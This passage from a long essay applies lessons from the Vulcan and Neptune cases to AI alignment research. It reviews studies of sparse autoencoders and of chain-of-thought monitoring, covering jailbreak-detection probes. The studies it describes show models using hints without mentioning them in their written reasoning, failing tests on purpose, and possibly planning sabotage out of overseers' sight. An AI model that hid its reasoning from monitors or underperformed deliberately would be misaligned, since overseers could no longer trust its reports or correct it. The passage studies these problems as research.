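| 0 ± 10 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 million |
| 0 ± 5 (Costa's choice) | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 7 × 10¹⁷ |

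Costa gives 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ in the last row, which is a small slip. Without the searches, someone who gave general relativity a prior probability of one in a thousand would still have preferred Vulcan. The choice of 20 arcseconds was also less generous to Vulcan than Costa says, since a typical size of 43 arcseconds would have cut the first factor from 400 to about 140.

In 1859 nobody had general relativity or the evidence from searches for Vulcan, which Costa writes accumulated "over decades". Costa also compares Neptune with random error but Vulcan with the correct theory, so his two results are not directly comparable.

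Costa's treatment of Neptune, applied to Vulcan in 1859, would have endorsed a planet that does not exist, because the only alternative in the calculation was absurd. That alternative was Newton's law with no extra matter, which leaves random error to explain the unexplained shift, then 38 arcseconds. With an uncertainty of 0.5 arcseconds, an error that large has a probability density of about 10⁻¹²⁵⁴. Vulcan does better than that by more than 1,200 powers of ten, even with Costa's full penalty for failed searches.

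A fairer rival for 1859 is "something else that we have not thought of", with the same typical shift of 20 arcseconds. The shift alone then favours neither side, so the comparison depends on the failed searches. Schwabe's and Herrick's counted heavily against a single bright planet but hardly at all against a ring of bodies too small to notice. Costa's arithmetic therefore explains well why physicists were right to drop Vulcan after 1915. For 1859 it supports only the weaker conclusion that one number and two free parameters left the question open, while existing observations made the simplest version unlikely.

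### Are famous cases any guide?

Pitt (2001), in *The Dilemma of Case Studies*, doubts that anyone can draw general lessons from episodes like these. If philosophers pick a case because it illustrates their point, they may have distorted the history to fit it. If they start from the history, they have no good reason to generalise from one case, "or even two or three". He also complains that nobody has criteria for what counts as a case, and lists 16 contexts in which to place Galileo, from the Counter-Reformation to his struggle to support his family. In his view, case studies are at best a source of ideas, and the value of a lesson from the past depends on how closely the past resembles the present.

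The table is small enough that these patterns could be due to chance. Four of the eight settled rows are successes and four are failures, so random placement would put both minuses for contrary evidence on failures 6 times in 28, or about one time in five. It would put at least three of the four minuses for free parameters on failures about one time in four. The effective sample is even smaller, because two rows cover the same particle at different dates and two defend phlogiston. The table also can't show how often rescues succeed, because it omits quick rescues, such as finding that a clock was slow, and weak excuses that historians never wrote about.

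The effect of hindsight is harder to measure. Bolinska and Martin, in *The Tragedy of the Canon*, argue that philosophers assembled their stock of famous cases haphazardly, often for reasons unrelated to the question at hand. One of their examples is the bright spot that the wave theory of light predicts in the middle of a disc's shadow. Augustin-Jean Fresnel entered a paper based on that theory in a prize competition on diffraction that the French Academy had announced in 1817. Siméon Denis Poisson, a judge who thought light consisted of particles, worked out that the theory implied the spot, which seemed absurd. François Arago looked and found it. Contrary to the textbook story that this won the argument for waves, the historical record suggests that the judges cared more about Fresnel's account of light passing a straight edge, an effect they already knew about, and that the believers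 in particles did not change their minds.

Bolinska and Martin propose testing whether a case can teach anything about evidence by asking whether the scientists would have reached a different conclusion if the evidence had been different. Cases that fail this test are less of a problem for the table than for most uses of history, because its last column records whether the planet or particle exists, not whether people believed in it. But historians who knew the answers wrote most of the accounts behind the scores. Dark matter shows how such accounts can mislead. According to Beyne and Marinoni, Zwicky was looking for dark matter, though many books say he introduced it in 1933 to save Newton's theory from a surprise. In a paper of January 1933, before his work on the Coma cluster, he argued that cosmic rays could not come from luminous matter, since most of the light reaching us comes from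 the Milky Way and most of the rays do not.

In reply to Pitt, Bolinska and Martin point out in an earlier paper, *Negotiating History*, that bias also affects other ways of gaining knowledge. Burian, in *The Dilemma of Case Studies Resolved*, agrees with Pitt that snapshots can't support universal rules, but thinks historians can learn by following one problem over time or comparing different approaches to it. Neptune and Vulcan suit this method unusually well. The two cases were 13 years apart, but the same man applied the same law and reasoning to both, so none of these can explain the difference in outcome.

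Schindler and Scholl (2020), in *Historical Case Studies*, compare famous cases to the fruit flies and mice that biologists study repeatedly. Their main example is Ignaz Semmelweis, who noticed in the 1840s that childbed fever killed nearly 10 per cent of mothers in one division of a Vienna clinic and about 3 per cent in the other. The contrast was unusually stark, but we can still learn about ordinary cases from unusual ones, just as biologists learned how ordinary nerves work by studying the squid's giant nerve fibre. Biologists can extend results from one species to another because the two share ancestors. Schindler and Scholl think that shared research traditions similarly give respectable grounds for extending a lesson from one historical case to another, without guaranteeing that it holds.

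This is a good defence of comparing Mercury with Uranus, or dark matter with both, because the same tradition of gravity research covers all three. It works poorly for AI alignment, which does not descend from celestial mechanics in any useful sense, so we have to check whether the features work the same way there.

### Where alignment research differs

Suppose a team trains a language model not to flatter its users and reports that the training works. A critic tries the training on a different model and finds that a one-line instruction to be frank does just as well. The team replies that the critic's model was too small for the method. This reply is a rescue like the astronomers', but it differs in four ways.

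**The claim is about usefulness.** A planet either exists or does not, but the usefulness of a training method depends on the model, the task, the resources it needs and the alternatives. The critic showed only that a technique needing fewer resources does equally well, not that the training fails, so the rival explanation here is often such a technique. A claim about usefulness also touches fewer other facts than a law does. Hall's change to gravity failed because the Moon has to obey the same law as Mercury. If the team says that its method works on large models, its results on small ones cannot refute that. The core claim also usually has a short track record, so a researcher has much less reason than Le Verrier to hold on to it.

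**Language models do not last.** Developers may replace a language model within months, whereas Uranus was the same planet in 1690 and in 1846, and Lalande's observations of 1795 were still good evidence about Neptune half a century later. If a rebuttal blames the old model and the team tests the method only on a new one, nobody learns whether the old result was a mistake. The team can also blame each new model for a failure, unless it said beforehand which models the method should work on. An advantage of frequent new models is that a claim about larger ones may be testable as soon as the next one appears, while physicists waited 26 years for a reactor and a detector good enough to catch a neutrino.

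**Interested parties choose the measures.** Le Verrier could not choose where Neptune was, and Galle, who had no part in the calculation, measured its position. In alignment research the proponents of a method often choose the data, the score and the technique to compare it with, and critics make the same choices for their own studies. Each choice acts as a free parameter, even if nobody writes it into a formula. Suppose that the training does nothing, and that each of 20 unrelated scores has a 5 per cent chance of showing an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one does is

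1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

so a team that reports only its best score will usually have something to report. Access is a further problem. Anyone with a telescope could look for Vulcan, but outsiders can study the inside of a commercial model only if its developer lets them.

**Decisions cannot wait.** Nobody had to act on the existence of Vulcan, so 49 years of argument did no harm. A developer has to decide whether to rely on a method before releasing a model. If p is the probability that the method works, B the benefit of relying on it when it does and H the harm of relying on it when it does not, then relying on it makes sense only if

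p > H / (B + H)

If relying on a method that fails would do nine times as much harm as relying on one that works would do good, the probability p that the method works has to be above 0.9 to justify relying on it. An experiment that would settle the question and uses resources worth a twentieth of the benefit is worth running whenever p is above about 0.05. So a rebuttal that leaves the method with a 40 per cent chance of working justifies running the experiment but not relying on the method. Historians of astronomy never had to separate those two decisions, because a wrong belief about Vulcan wasted only some telescope time.

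### Questions to ask about a rebuttal

The first three questions come from the table columns that best separated successes from failures in the historical cases. The others cover features that can't be scored in the table when a rescue is proposed.

1. **Which assumption does the rebuttal blame, and what reason did anyone have to believe it before the negative result?** If the team assumed that a small model would do only because it was cheap, giving that up costs little. If several earlier studies had found that the size of the model made no difference, it costs a lot.

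2. **What evidence already counts against the new assumption?** Le Verrier asked this about his own planet. The team should look for small models on which the method did work, which would be awkward for the claim that it needs a large one.

3. **What else does the new assumption explain, and how much did its proponents leave open?** "Too small" explains one failure and fits any model that fails. "Fails below ten billion parameters and improves steadily above that" can be wrong in several ways. (A language model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.)

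4. **What result would make the proponents give up the rebuttal?** They should name it before anyone runs the test, along with a model, a score and a date. If a failed test would only lead them to ask for a larger model, the test can help the method but cannot hurt it.

5. **Can somebody else run that test?** Peters could criticise Watson's sighting because he knew how Watson had marked his cardboard circles. A critic of the training method needs the model, the data and a list of all the scores the team tried, including the ones it didn't report.

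6. **What is the best alternative explanation, and has anybody worked on it?** The alternative may be that the method does not work, or that a simple instruction works as well. A lack of good alternatives is weak support for the rebuttal if nobody has spent much time looking for one.

7. **How has the rebuttal changed since its proponents first made it?** Fermi's version of the neutrino made more predictions than Pauli's. A rebuttal that moves from "the model was too small" to "no existing model is large enough" makes fewer.

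8. **Does the rebuttal support more research on the method, or relying on it now?** If proponents want people to rely on it, they also need to say how likely the method is to fail and what would happen if it did.

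## Do the defences of sparse autoencoders, a tool for reading AI models, hold up?

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, which it recalculates at each of its many layers. Alignment researchers want to read these numbers because they might show that a user means harm or that the model is deceiving someone. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites each list as a few active items from a large dictionary. Researchers call these items *features* and hope that each one stands for a single concept, such as French text. In early 2025, several teams reported that much simpler techniques did better than SAEs, and defenders of SAEs replied.

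### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be the model's list of numbers for one token. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes a second list z, with one entry for the strength of each feature. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to make x̂, a copy of x. One common way to train an SAE, according to Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, is to minimise

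loss = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ · (|z₁| + |z₂| + … )

The first term grows when the copy is inaccurate, and the second grows when the SAE uses many features. The number λ sets the balance between them. Another version has no second term and keeps only the K largest entries of z.

Suppose a model has only two neurons but represents three concepts, each as a direction:

- dogs = (1, 0)
- French = (−0.5, 0.87)
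- computer code = (−0.5, −0.87)

A token that is French with strength 2 gives x = (−1, 1.73). The strengths (0, 2, 0) copy this exactly. So do (1, 3, 1), because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. With λ = 0.1 the first answer costs 0.2 and the second 0.5, so training favours the one a person would want. (A French strength of 1.95 costs slightly less still, so the cheapest copy is a little too weak.)

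Neither neuron stands for a single concept. The first changes with all three, and the second rises for French and falls for code. The arrangement works only because few concepts are present at once. If all three were equally present, both neurons would be at zero and nobody could recover the concepts from them.

Real dictionaries can have a million features, too many for people to label. So researchers show another language model the texts in which a feature is strongly active and ask it what the texts have in common. They use the answer as the feature's label and score it by how well it predicts where the feature is active in other texts.

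### A tool that came from a rescue

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became popular because of an earlier rescue. The core claim was that people can divide a model's internal activity into parts with understandable meanings, and the auxiliary hypothesis was that these parts are single neurons. The anomaly was that many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, as in the example above. They called this *superposition*. Some evidence besides the anomaly already supported the proposal, since researchers had found that a simple linear calculation on a model's activity could recover a word's part of speech. The proposal could also be tested. If concepts are directions and few are active at once, dictionary learning, an older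 technique for splitting signals into a few components, should find units that are easier to understand than neurons.

In 2023 two teams reported that sparse autoencoders could find interpretable features in language models. One was Trenton Bricken's team at Anthropic, and the other published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Peng and colleagues mention features for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers among the early results. A year later Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a much larger model and strengthened it to make a chatbot that brought the bridge into every response.

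The rescue passed a test, but the test supported only the claim that features are easier to label than neurons. Nobody has a list of the concepts a model really uses, so we can't check a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features against one.

### The negative results

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, argued that if SAEs improve our understanding of models, they should help with some practical task where success is hard to fake. They chose *probing*, training a small classifier to read a property of a text from the model's internal activity. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player or a headline ran on the front page. An ordinary probe uses the activity directly, while their SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

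The researchers expected SAEs to help most in difficult conditions, so they also tested small data sets, unbalanced ones, wrong labels and test texts unlike the training texts. To avoid picking winners with hindsight, they simulated a practitioner who chooses among five ordinary methods by their scores on a validation set. They then added SAE probes to the options and checked whether the practitioner's scores on fresh data improved. With plenty of data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Adding SAE probes did not help with small or unbalanced data sets either. For wrong labels and unfamiliar texts, the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with an ordinary one, and the SAE probe did no better.

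One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the texts, because the feature was not active on the French phrase at all.

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one data set. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2 per cent of data sets when every probe read only the last token. The figure rose to 19.6 per cent when the SAE probes could use the whole text, then fell to 8.7 per cent once the ordinary probes could also do this well. In a blog post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team say they "really wanted SAEs to win", but that promising early results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once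 they had worked hard on the simple method.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different methods detect a concept in a text and how well they *steer* a model, which means changing its activity while it writes so that a chosen concept appears in its answers. It used 500 concepts at each of two layers in two of Google's open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. To score steering, another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores 0 on any of them gets 0.

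| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a light form of retraining | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method, which finds one direction from labelled examples | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means, the average activity with the concept minus the average without it | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
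| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

The last two rows differ only in how the team chose the feature. A better choice removed most of the gap in detection but did not improve steering. The team took its concepts from the automatic labels of these SAEs, and it conceded that the labels were often shallow and partly responsible for the poor scores.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, challenged the evidence that had made SAEs attractive. They took the Pythia models, a family of open language models of different sizes, and replaced their parameters with random numbers, erasing everything the models had learned. They trained SAEs on the original and randomised models, had a language model label the features and scored the labels. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters,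 the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. A control in which each token received fresh random numbers every time scored near chance, so the test could produce low scores.

Bricken's team had found that such scores did separate trained from random models, but it had used a model with a single layer. Heap and colleagues also found a wider gap in small models. They think random models may score well because language itself consists of many rare items, which even a random network preserves. The trained and randomised models still differed on one measure. In the trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider variety of tokens, while features in the randomised models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. So the trained models may well contain more abstract features, but a high average score for the labels is poor evidence of them.

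Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained probes to detect harmful requests, some of which contained jailbreaks, phrases meant to get round a model's refusals. They used 4,046 training examples and tested the probes on 3,850 from other sources, with unfamiliar jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe reached an AUC of 0.999. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features could fit them, but did distinctly worse on the test examples.

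The team suspected that its SAEs had seen too little chat, since it had trained them on ordinary text. It tested this explanation by retraining them on conversations, which closed about half the gap, so the rescue was partly right.

In March 2025 the team announced that it would make SAE research a lower priority. It cited its own result, the two studies of probing and steering, and earlier work in which SAEs did worse than simpler ways of making a model forget knowledge useful for biological weapons. The team said that successes should have been easier to find if SAEs were a big step forward, and speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in them, but it did not call SAEs useless.

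### "They chose the wrong features"

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, blame the way Wu and colleagues picked features. They reject the assumption that a feature active on texts about a concept will also make the model write about that concept. For example, they strengthened a feature in an early layer that is active on the word "primary". Nothing useful happened at first, and when they strengthened it further, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". Strengthening a feature for hair in a later layer worked much better, and the model wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

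Researchers can find the useful features by giving each one an *output score*. They identify the words a feature's direction points to, strengthen the feature while the model continues the phrase "In my experience," and measure how much more likely those words become. This takes one run of the model and no labelled examples. Most features that scored well had little connection with the words that activate them, and most were in the last third of the layers.

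This was a good rescue in several respects when it was proposed. There was little reason to believe the assumption it gave up, and earlier studies had already found that what activates a feature poorly predicts what it does. Wu and colleagues' own table also supports this finding, since features chosen for detecting concepts better did not steer better. Anyone could also check the claim, because the models, SAEs and concept lists are public.

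The improvement is smaller than it first appears, however. The table gives steering scores for Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues' own run with no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
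| LoRA, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompt, as Wu and colleagues reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over Wu and colleagues' published figures. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, three quarters of the total rise came before filtering. They suggest that this earlier rise may have come from drawing different instructions from the same data sets, or from instability in the language model acting as judge. Either cause could have raised the other methods' scores too, but they copied those scores from the earlier study instead of rerunning the methods.

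They also say that at layer 20 the filtered SAEs score 90.7 per cent as high as the best comparable method. That is the ratio to LoRA's 0.602, and the ratio to ReFT-r1's 0.630 is 87 per cent. The benchmark pairs each concept with one feature, so discarding a feature seems to mean discarding its concept. If so, the filtered SAEs' 0.546 is an average over the concepts that SAEs steer well, while the figures for the other methods cover all 500.

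Two later studies support the diagnosis. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several steering methods and tasks, the features whose activity best tracks a behaviour are not the best for producing it. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, call their work a partial rebuttal of the benchmark. Their pipeline used labelled examples to choose and label features, and their SAEs performed nearly as well as LoRA.

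So the rebuttal was right that poor selection held the scores down. But LoRA scored well below a plain request in the prompt, and SAEs had appealed partly because they needed no labelled examples. The rebuttal doesn't help SAEs with probing either, because Kantamneni and colleagues did use labelled examples to choose their features, and they allowed up to 128 features at a time.

### "SAEs are for finding what nobody specified"

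Peng and colleagues narrow the claim without disputing the results. They argue that SAEs may be a poor choice for acting on known concepts and still be especially good for discovering unknown ones. In probing and steering, the researcher names a concept and uses the SAE to detect or produce it. In other tasks, the researcher doesn't know the concept beforehand and wants a list of candidates, such as possible reasons people click on a headline.

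They give reasons to expect SAEs to do worse than other methods at the first kind of task. An SAE's copy cannot contain more information about a token than the original, so a probe on the original has at least as much information to use. Prompting steers well because developers train models to follow instructions. These reasons explain the results on probing, steering and harmful requests, while Arad and colleagues' explanation does not cover all three. Accepting them also does little to weaken the case for SAEs as discovery tools, since nobody had shown that a tool for discovery must be good at detection.

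But the distinction was drawn after the results it sorts, and the evidence for its positive side came mainly from two pieces of work. In one, Rajiv Movva, who also co-wrote the position paper, and his colleagues used SAEs to generate hypotheses about headlines and US congressional speeches. In the other, Anthropic researchers traced which concepts a model represents while it adds numbers or writes a poem.

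By June 2025 there was also some awkward evidence from Kantamneni and colleagues, who had used SAEs for a discovery task, finding flaws in data sets. In a collection of human and AI-written texts, a punctuation feature showed that the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The team found the same thing with an ordinary probe by running it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it responded most. SAEs did better in one case, a data set of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. Many of the labels were wrong, and a single SAE feature classified the mislabelled sentences considerably better than the ordinary probe did.

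Similarly, an SAE feature for question marks led the DeepMind team to notice that all the harmful requests in their data were instructions rather than questions. They thought they might never have seen this with ordinary probes alone, but acknowledged that Kantamneni and colleagues had found such flaws without SAEs.

Heap's result matters to someone who claims to have found the concepts a model uses in arithmetic, because those features need to come from the model's training. Someone studying headlines wants features that describe the text, and can use them even if a random network would have produced them too.

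*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises the further difficulty that two SAEs trained in the same way on the same model and data may learn different concepts. This matters little for detecting a known concept, because researchers can check whether a feature detects it. It matters more for discovering concepts, because which ones an SAE finds depends partly on chance. Researchers can still test each hypothesis about headlines on new headlines, but they can't as easily check a claim about what a model represents.

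The rebuttal's main weakness is that Peng and colleagues don't say what would count against it. They write that failures on known concepts need not discourage anyone, yet they also welcome successes there. A test would have to compare how well different tools discover things. Someone could plant a hidden flaw in each of several data sets or models, then give one team an SAE and another an ordinary probe and a language model that proposes concepts. If the second team found as many flaws in the same time, that would seriously weaken the rebuttal.

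### What the dictionary leaves out

Subtracting an SAE's copy from the original leaves a remainder, x − x̂. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), by Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark, calls this remainder "dark matter", after the astronomers' term, and argues that it has structure and is not just noise. A defender of SAEs can then explain the failures by saying that the information a probe needs may be in the remainder, and that a better SAE would capture it.

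The paper appeared in October 2024, before any of the results above, so nobody invented its idea to save SAEs from them. Engels and Tegmark later helped write the critical study of probing.

The DeepMind team's figures show that the remainder can matter. A linear probe trained on the SAE's copy had a lower AUC than one trained on the original, by 0.0018 on familiar kinds of request and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the copy had lost something useful for recognising harmful requests. Training on conversations reduced the second gap only to 0.039.

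But the remainder can have structure even when the dictionary isn't missing a concept. In the example with two neurons, the copy with the lowest combined error and penalty has a French strength of 1.95 instead of 2. The remainder is 0.05 of the French direction, so it is entirely structured, but it comes from the penalty term, and the dictionary contains all three concepts. A remainder could also come from missing concepts, or from something in the model that no short list of directions describes. A larger dictionary would help only if concepts were missing.

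Kantamneni and colleagues' data count against that hope. They tried dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and a million features, and the size made little difference to probing. Among eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Letting more features be active at once did help, but it gives up some of the sparseness that was supposed to make SAEs readable. Jørgensen and Hansen likewise found that extreme sparseness may not be needed for steering.

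These tests involved only a few SAEs, and the comparison of designs used the smaller Gemma model. A better kind of SAE could still do better, and the DeepMind team singled out the recent "Matryoshka" design as an encouraging sign. But as long as new designs keep appearing, a defender can answer any failure by saying that the next SAE will capture what earlier ones missed. That claim becomes testable when someone names a design, a size and a score in advance.

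### What were SAEs supposed to do?

Part of this dispute is about what SAEs are for. The DeepMind team describes an ambitious aim, finding the true set of concepts inside a model, and a modest one, building tools that give an imperfect but useful understanding. It considers SAEs far from the ambitious aim and doubts that a true set of concepts exists, so it judged them by the modest one. It reasoned that if SAEs would eventually be useful for hard problems, they should already make something new possible.

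Other researchers hold SAEs to other standards. Arad and colleagues ask whether SAEs can steer a model nearly as well as methods that need labelled examples. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* treats getting the same features from two training runs as a "bare minimum", which makes sense only if the features are supposed to be real. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of 138 studies, lists recoverability, interpretability and utility separately in its subtitle. SAEs can meet one of these standards without meeting another, as with the features from Heap's random networks, which were easy to label but could not have come from anything the models had learned.

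The critics reply that without a list of true concepts, beating a simple method at a practical task is the best available check. That is persuasive when somebody offers SAEs as a way to monitor or control a model, but less so as a test of whether SAEs have found the model's real concepts. The DeepMind team had expected a probe built from a few meaningful features to ignore accidental patterns and so cope better with unfamiliar requests. Afterwards it was unsure whether even a perfect SAE would beat a linear probe. "Harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of concepts in the model, or the SAEs might have learned the right concepts badly, missed some of them, or represented the accidental patterns just as well as the real ones. The team guessed that several of these were true.

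The two sides are closer on discovery than their papers' titles suggest. The DeepMind team remained enthusiastic about using SAEs to explore mysterious failures in models, and Peng and colleagues recommend much the same use. They disagree mostly about how much work SAEs deserve, since Peng and colleagues call them underexplored. A developer who wants to catch harmful requests now doesn't have to settle that disagreement, because the linear probe that did best in DeepMind's comparison already works and takes little compute.

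## Does the defence of reading AI models' written reasoning hold up?

Reading a model's internal numbers takes special tools, but many current models also write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. Overseers hope to find signs of bad intent in this text before a model acts, and AI companies already have other language models check it. The text can help when a model's actions are ambiguous. For example, if a model does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, its answers alone won't show whether it failed on purpose, but its written reasoning might.

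The core claim is that someone who reads a model's chain of thought can catch dangerous reasoning. This depends on the auxiliary hypothesis that whatever drives the model's answer also appears in its chain of thought. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it meets this condition, and since 2023 they have found many that do not.

### Clues that models used but did not mention

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues published *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models similar questions that differed in some feature meant to bias the answer, such as an expert's supposed opinion or a pattern in the position of the correct options. The models' answers shifted with the bias, but the models did not mention it in their explanations.

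Turpin's team had only asked its models to reason step by step. By 2025 developers were training models to produce long chains of thought, so Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two such models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions, including a user's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata and grading code that gave the answer away. In the cases where a hint changed the model's answer, they counted how often the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

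According to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models used hints more often but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

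Young tried the same kinds of hint on 12 openly available models. Their rates ran from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for a later DeepSeek model. These figures depend partly on the classification method, since three methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found another problem in a similar test that Anthropic had published with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, 2025). Anthropic had assumed that Claude used the clue if it got a question wrong without the clue and right with it. But when METR put 198 questions to Claude twice without a clue, Claude corrected 16 of its 52 wrong answers the second time. Some of the answers counted as undisclosed use of the clue must therefore have been lucky guesses. METR still found low disclosure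 on easy clues after ruling out guessing, so the anomaly was real.

### The rescue and what it predicts

In July 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a defence of reading the chain of thought, and METR made much the same argument a month later. A language model produces each token in one *forward pass*, a single run through its layers. The clues in the earlier tests were so simple that a model could use them within one pass and gained nothing by writing about them. Those omissions therefore show little about tasks that a model can't do without writing, because it has to work through the necessary steps in the text. Most people can likewise work out 7 × 8 in their heads but need paper for 4,729 × 683. METR expects that planning sabotage, for example, will usually be complex enough that a model has to write out its reasoning.

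The rescue gives up the assumption that a model which leaves out easy clues will also leave out hard reasoning. To see what it predicts, let q be the chance that a model can work out a clue without writing, and let s be the chance that it leaves the clue out when it can. Then, roughly,

disclosure = 1 − q × s

For clues that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could always read silently, q is 1, so a 25 per cent disclosure rate gives s = 0.75. The obvious rival explanation is that models leave clues out regardless of how hard the clues are.

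| Chance of solving the clue without writing (q) | Disclosure if the rescue is right | Disclosure if difficulty makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 25% |
| 70% | 48% | 25% |
| 10% | 93% | 25% |
| 1% | 99% | 25% |

The argument implies only that the steps must appear. A model could write out every step of working through a clue and still give a false account of where the clue came from.

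The defence was a good rescue in mid-2025, judged by most of the questions that helped with the historical cases. Hardly anyone had tested the assumption it gave up. Lanham and colleagues had already found in 2023 that the effect of written reasoning on the answer varies a great deal between tasks, which counts mildly in the defence's favour. The defence also had little room for adjustment, because researchers can measure q separately by making the model answer immediately.

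The main contrary evidence came from *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), a study of ordinary prompts with no planted hints. Some models, for instance, gave the same answer to logically contradictory questions and justified it with different reasoning each time. But the study did not show that the models needed to write anything to reach those answers, so it did not contradict the rescue.

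Another rival explanation was that whether a model discloses a hint depends on the kind of hint. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, and that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent. A fair test of the rescue therefore needed many kinds of hint as well as different levels of difficulty.

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that leaving out a hint makes an explanation incomplete rather than unfaithful, because no short text can record everything a model computes. Many of the chains that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures, more than half of them in some models. This is a reasonable defence of the explanations, but it doesn't help a monitor that needs the omitted information.

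### METR's test

METR wrote 131 clues. The easy ones stated the answer. One harder clue was a note on a change to some code, which gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. To prevent guessing, METR used difficult maths problems whose answers are whole numbers, and kept only those that a model had failed all ten times it tried. It also dropped clues that the model could not reliably solve even with written reasoning. It ran the test on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B.

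In 21,272 runs the clue was too hard to use without writing. METR found only three of these in which the chain of thought plausibly showed neither the steps nor any mention of the clue, and it was not sure that the models had used the clue in those three. Disclosure was above 97 per cent for every clue with a q of 0.7 or lower. It rose much more steeply than the formula gives, perhaps because a model that is only fairly sure of an answer will check it in writing.

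This success depends on what counts as disclosure. Anthropic counted only whether the model mentioned the clue, and by that measure disclosure was unreliable even on hard clues. METR's looser measure also accepted a chain of thought that showed every major step. In one of METR's invented examples, the model does the clue's arithmetic correctly but claims to have seen it in a dream. The looser measure is fair because the rescue implied only that the steps must appear, but these results are not evidence that models are honest about their reasons.

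METR then tested how often a monitor, OpenAI's o3, could tell that a model had used a clue. METR gave o3 the maths problem and the model's reasoning and answer, but not the clue. o3 caught 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of the others. It caught about 99 per cent even on the easiest clues, which is better than the rescue predicts.

Two things weaken this evidence a little. The runs with clues used harder maths problems than the runs without, which may have given o3 something else to rely on. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt, because without it Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of the clues more than 85 per cent of the time. Later models use the clues even less, and *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's admission that this made its tests of Claude Opus 4 less informative.

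The false alarms also matter more in practice than in the test. Suppose 10 runs in 10,000 involve something bad. A monitor with METR's error rates would catch all or nearly all of them, but also flag about 380 runs with nothing wrong.

### Hard for which model, and in which part of the task?

Emmons and colleagues had tested only Google's Gemini models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe repeated the experiment on eleven models from six families in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026). They planted hints towards wrong answers in science questions that each model could normally get right. Then they measured how much more often a model followed the hint without mentioning it than it chose the same wrong answer when given no hint.

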